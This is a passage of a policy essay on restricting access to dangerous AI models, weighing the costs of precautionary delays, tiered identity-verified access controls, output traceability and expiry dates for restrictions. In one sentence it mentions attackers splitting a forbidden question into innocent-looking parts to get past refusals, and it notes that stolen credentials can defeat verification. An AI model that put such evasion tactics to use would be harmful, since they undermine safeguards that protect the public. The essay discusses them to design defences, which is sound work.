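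This argument for precaution can hold even if the catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose a model might enable an attack that does $100 billion of damage, and withholding it for six months while researchers test it would cost legitimate users $500 million. If the tests would reliably reveal the danger and lead to a remedy, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of such an attack is above 0.5%. If they would do so only half the time, the chance has to be above 1%.

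Nobody can measure such a chance to within half a percentage point, so people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions. The calculation also depends on researchers learning something during the delay. If they would know no more after six months than they do now, the same reasoning would justify another six months, and then another.

As opponents of precaution fear, a restriction on a rare danger can't easily be seen to fail, because each quiet year looks like success whether or not the restriction contributed. An official who lifts it will be blamed for the next attack, but nobody will blame an official who keeps it for the software flaws that excluded programmers could have found. The few people who gain from restricted access know that they do, while most of those who lose by it don't know what they are missing.

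The drawbacks of a restriction start at once, and the security experts who signed the open letter of June 2026 objected to them on defenders' behalf. Lifting a restriction later does not undo a break-in that happened because a defender lacked the model.

The events of 2026 give only limited support to the fear that restrictions will become permanent. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. The government-requested preview of GPT-5.6 Sol was also meant to last only weeks, and Anthropic released a filtered model to the public two months after announcing Glasswing. But in each case the developer was losing sales, which gave it a strong reason to press for wider access. No developer would have that reason to oppose a law against possessing a free model. Anthropic and OpenAI have also continued to limit their least restricted cyber models to approved users.

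The argument for precaution is stronger for biological and chemical weapons than for cyberattacks. Relatively few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and a model can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities the way it can fix a browser's. In cybersecurity, the same model can be used for both attack and defence, so withholding it could also lead to a disaster. A cautious government then has to compare two uncertain dangers, and it can't determine which is worse by appealing to precaution.

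### Finer controls

The conflict would be milder if restrictions blocked fewer legitimate users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes sorting a model's answers by subject and risk, and requiring stronger proof of identity or qualifications for riskier ones. Anyone could get basic biology, but information about a common gene-editing technique would require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. To counter attackers who split a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones, the system would refuse the sensitive parts by default.

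Verification is clearly attractive where a provider already refuses everyone, since it gives legitimate users an option they didn't have. It burdens them where the information was previously open. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That figure is an average, though, and a virologist might face a check on most questions while other users face none.

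In the example with $20,000 of harm per attacker, verification could turn restriction B's net loss of $1.4 million into a net gain. Suppose that 2,400 of the 3,000 blocked legitimate users pass a check that costs each of them $100 in time and fees, and that 5 of the 80 blocked attackers also pass. The restriction then prevents $1.5 million of harm and costs legitimate users $840,000, for a net gain of $660,000. If 50 attackers passed instead, using stolen or purchased credentials, the restriction would prevent only $600,000 of harm, for a net loss of $240,000.

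Nobody has tested Wybitul's full system, and some dangerous knowledge may be inseparable from knowledge that ordinary work requires. Certificates may not exist in every country, so Wybitul suggests reviewing affected researchers by hand. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is a partial version of the idea, though its lower tier removed few refusals. Finer controls reduce the burden on users partly by concentrating more power in the provider, which decides about more people and can link their names to sensitive questions.

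Some controls at the first stage of the chain hardly burden legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell recommend measures that make misuse easier to trace, such as records of who produced which output, because they give investigators more information to act on later. These measures reduce users' privacy, and they work only on people who can't switch to a model that keeps no records.

### Expiry dates and planned review

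An expiry date more directly addresses the fear that a restriction will become permanent. If a restriction ends after six months unless someone renews it, its supporters have to make their case again. The period could match the time that capabilities usually take to spread. A known date also gives defenders a deadline for their repairs.

The standard for renewing a restriction matters more than the renewal date. Supporters can't prove that the restriction prevented a catastrophe, and opponents can't prove that lifting it is safe, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. A review could instead use measures such as how much more the model can do than the best freely available one, how many legitimate applicants the provider has turned away and how many known flaws remain unfixed. The government or provider should publish these tests when it imposes the restriction, so that it can't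 choose convenient ones later.

Anthropic set no expiry date for Glasswing's restriction, but said it would make models like Mythos Preview widely available once it had strong enough safeguards. It released Fable 5 a week after the June expansion. Anthropic itself judged whether the safeguards were strong enough. An outside reviewer with access to the test results would make such a decision more credible, provided the reviewer didn't also benefit from the restriction.

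Automatic expiry suits restrictions on hosted models, because the provider can restore them if misuse rises. It would be reckless for unpublished weights, because a missed deadline could lead to their release. A review date still makes sense for weights, but they should stay private until someone decides to publish them.
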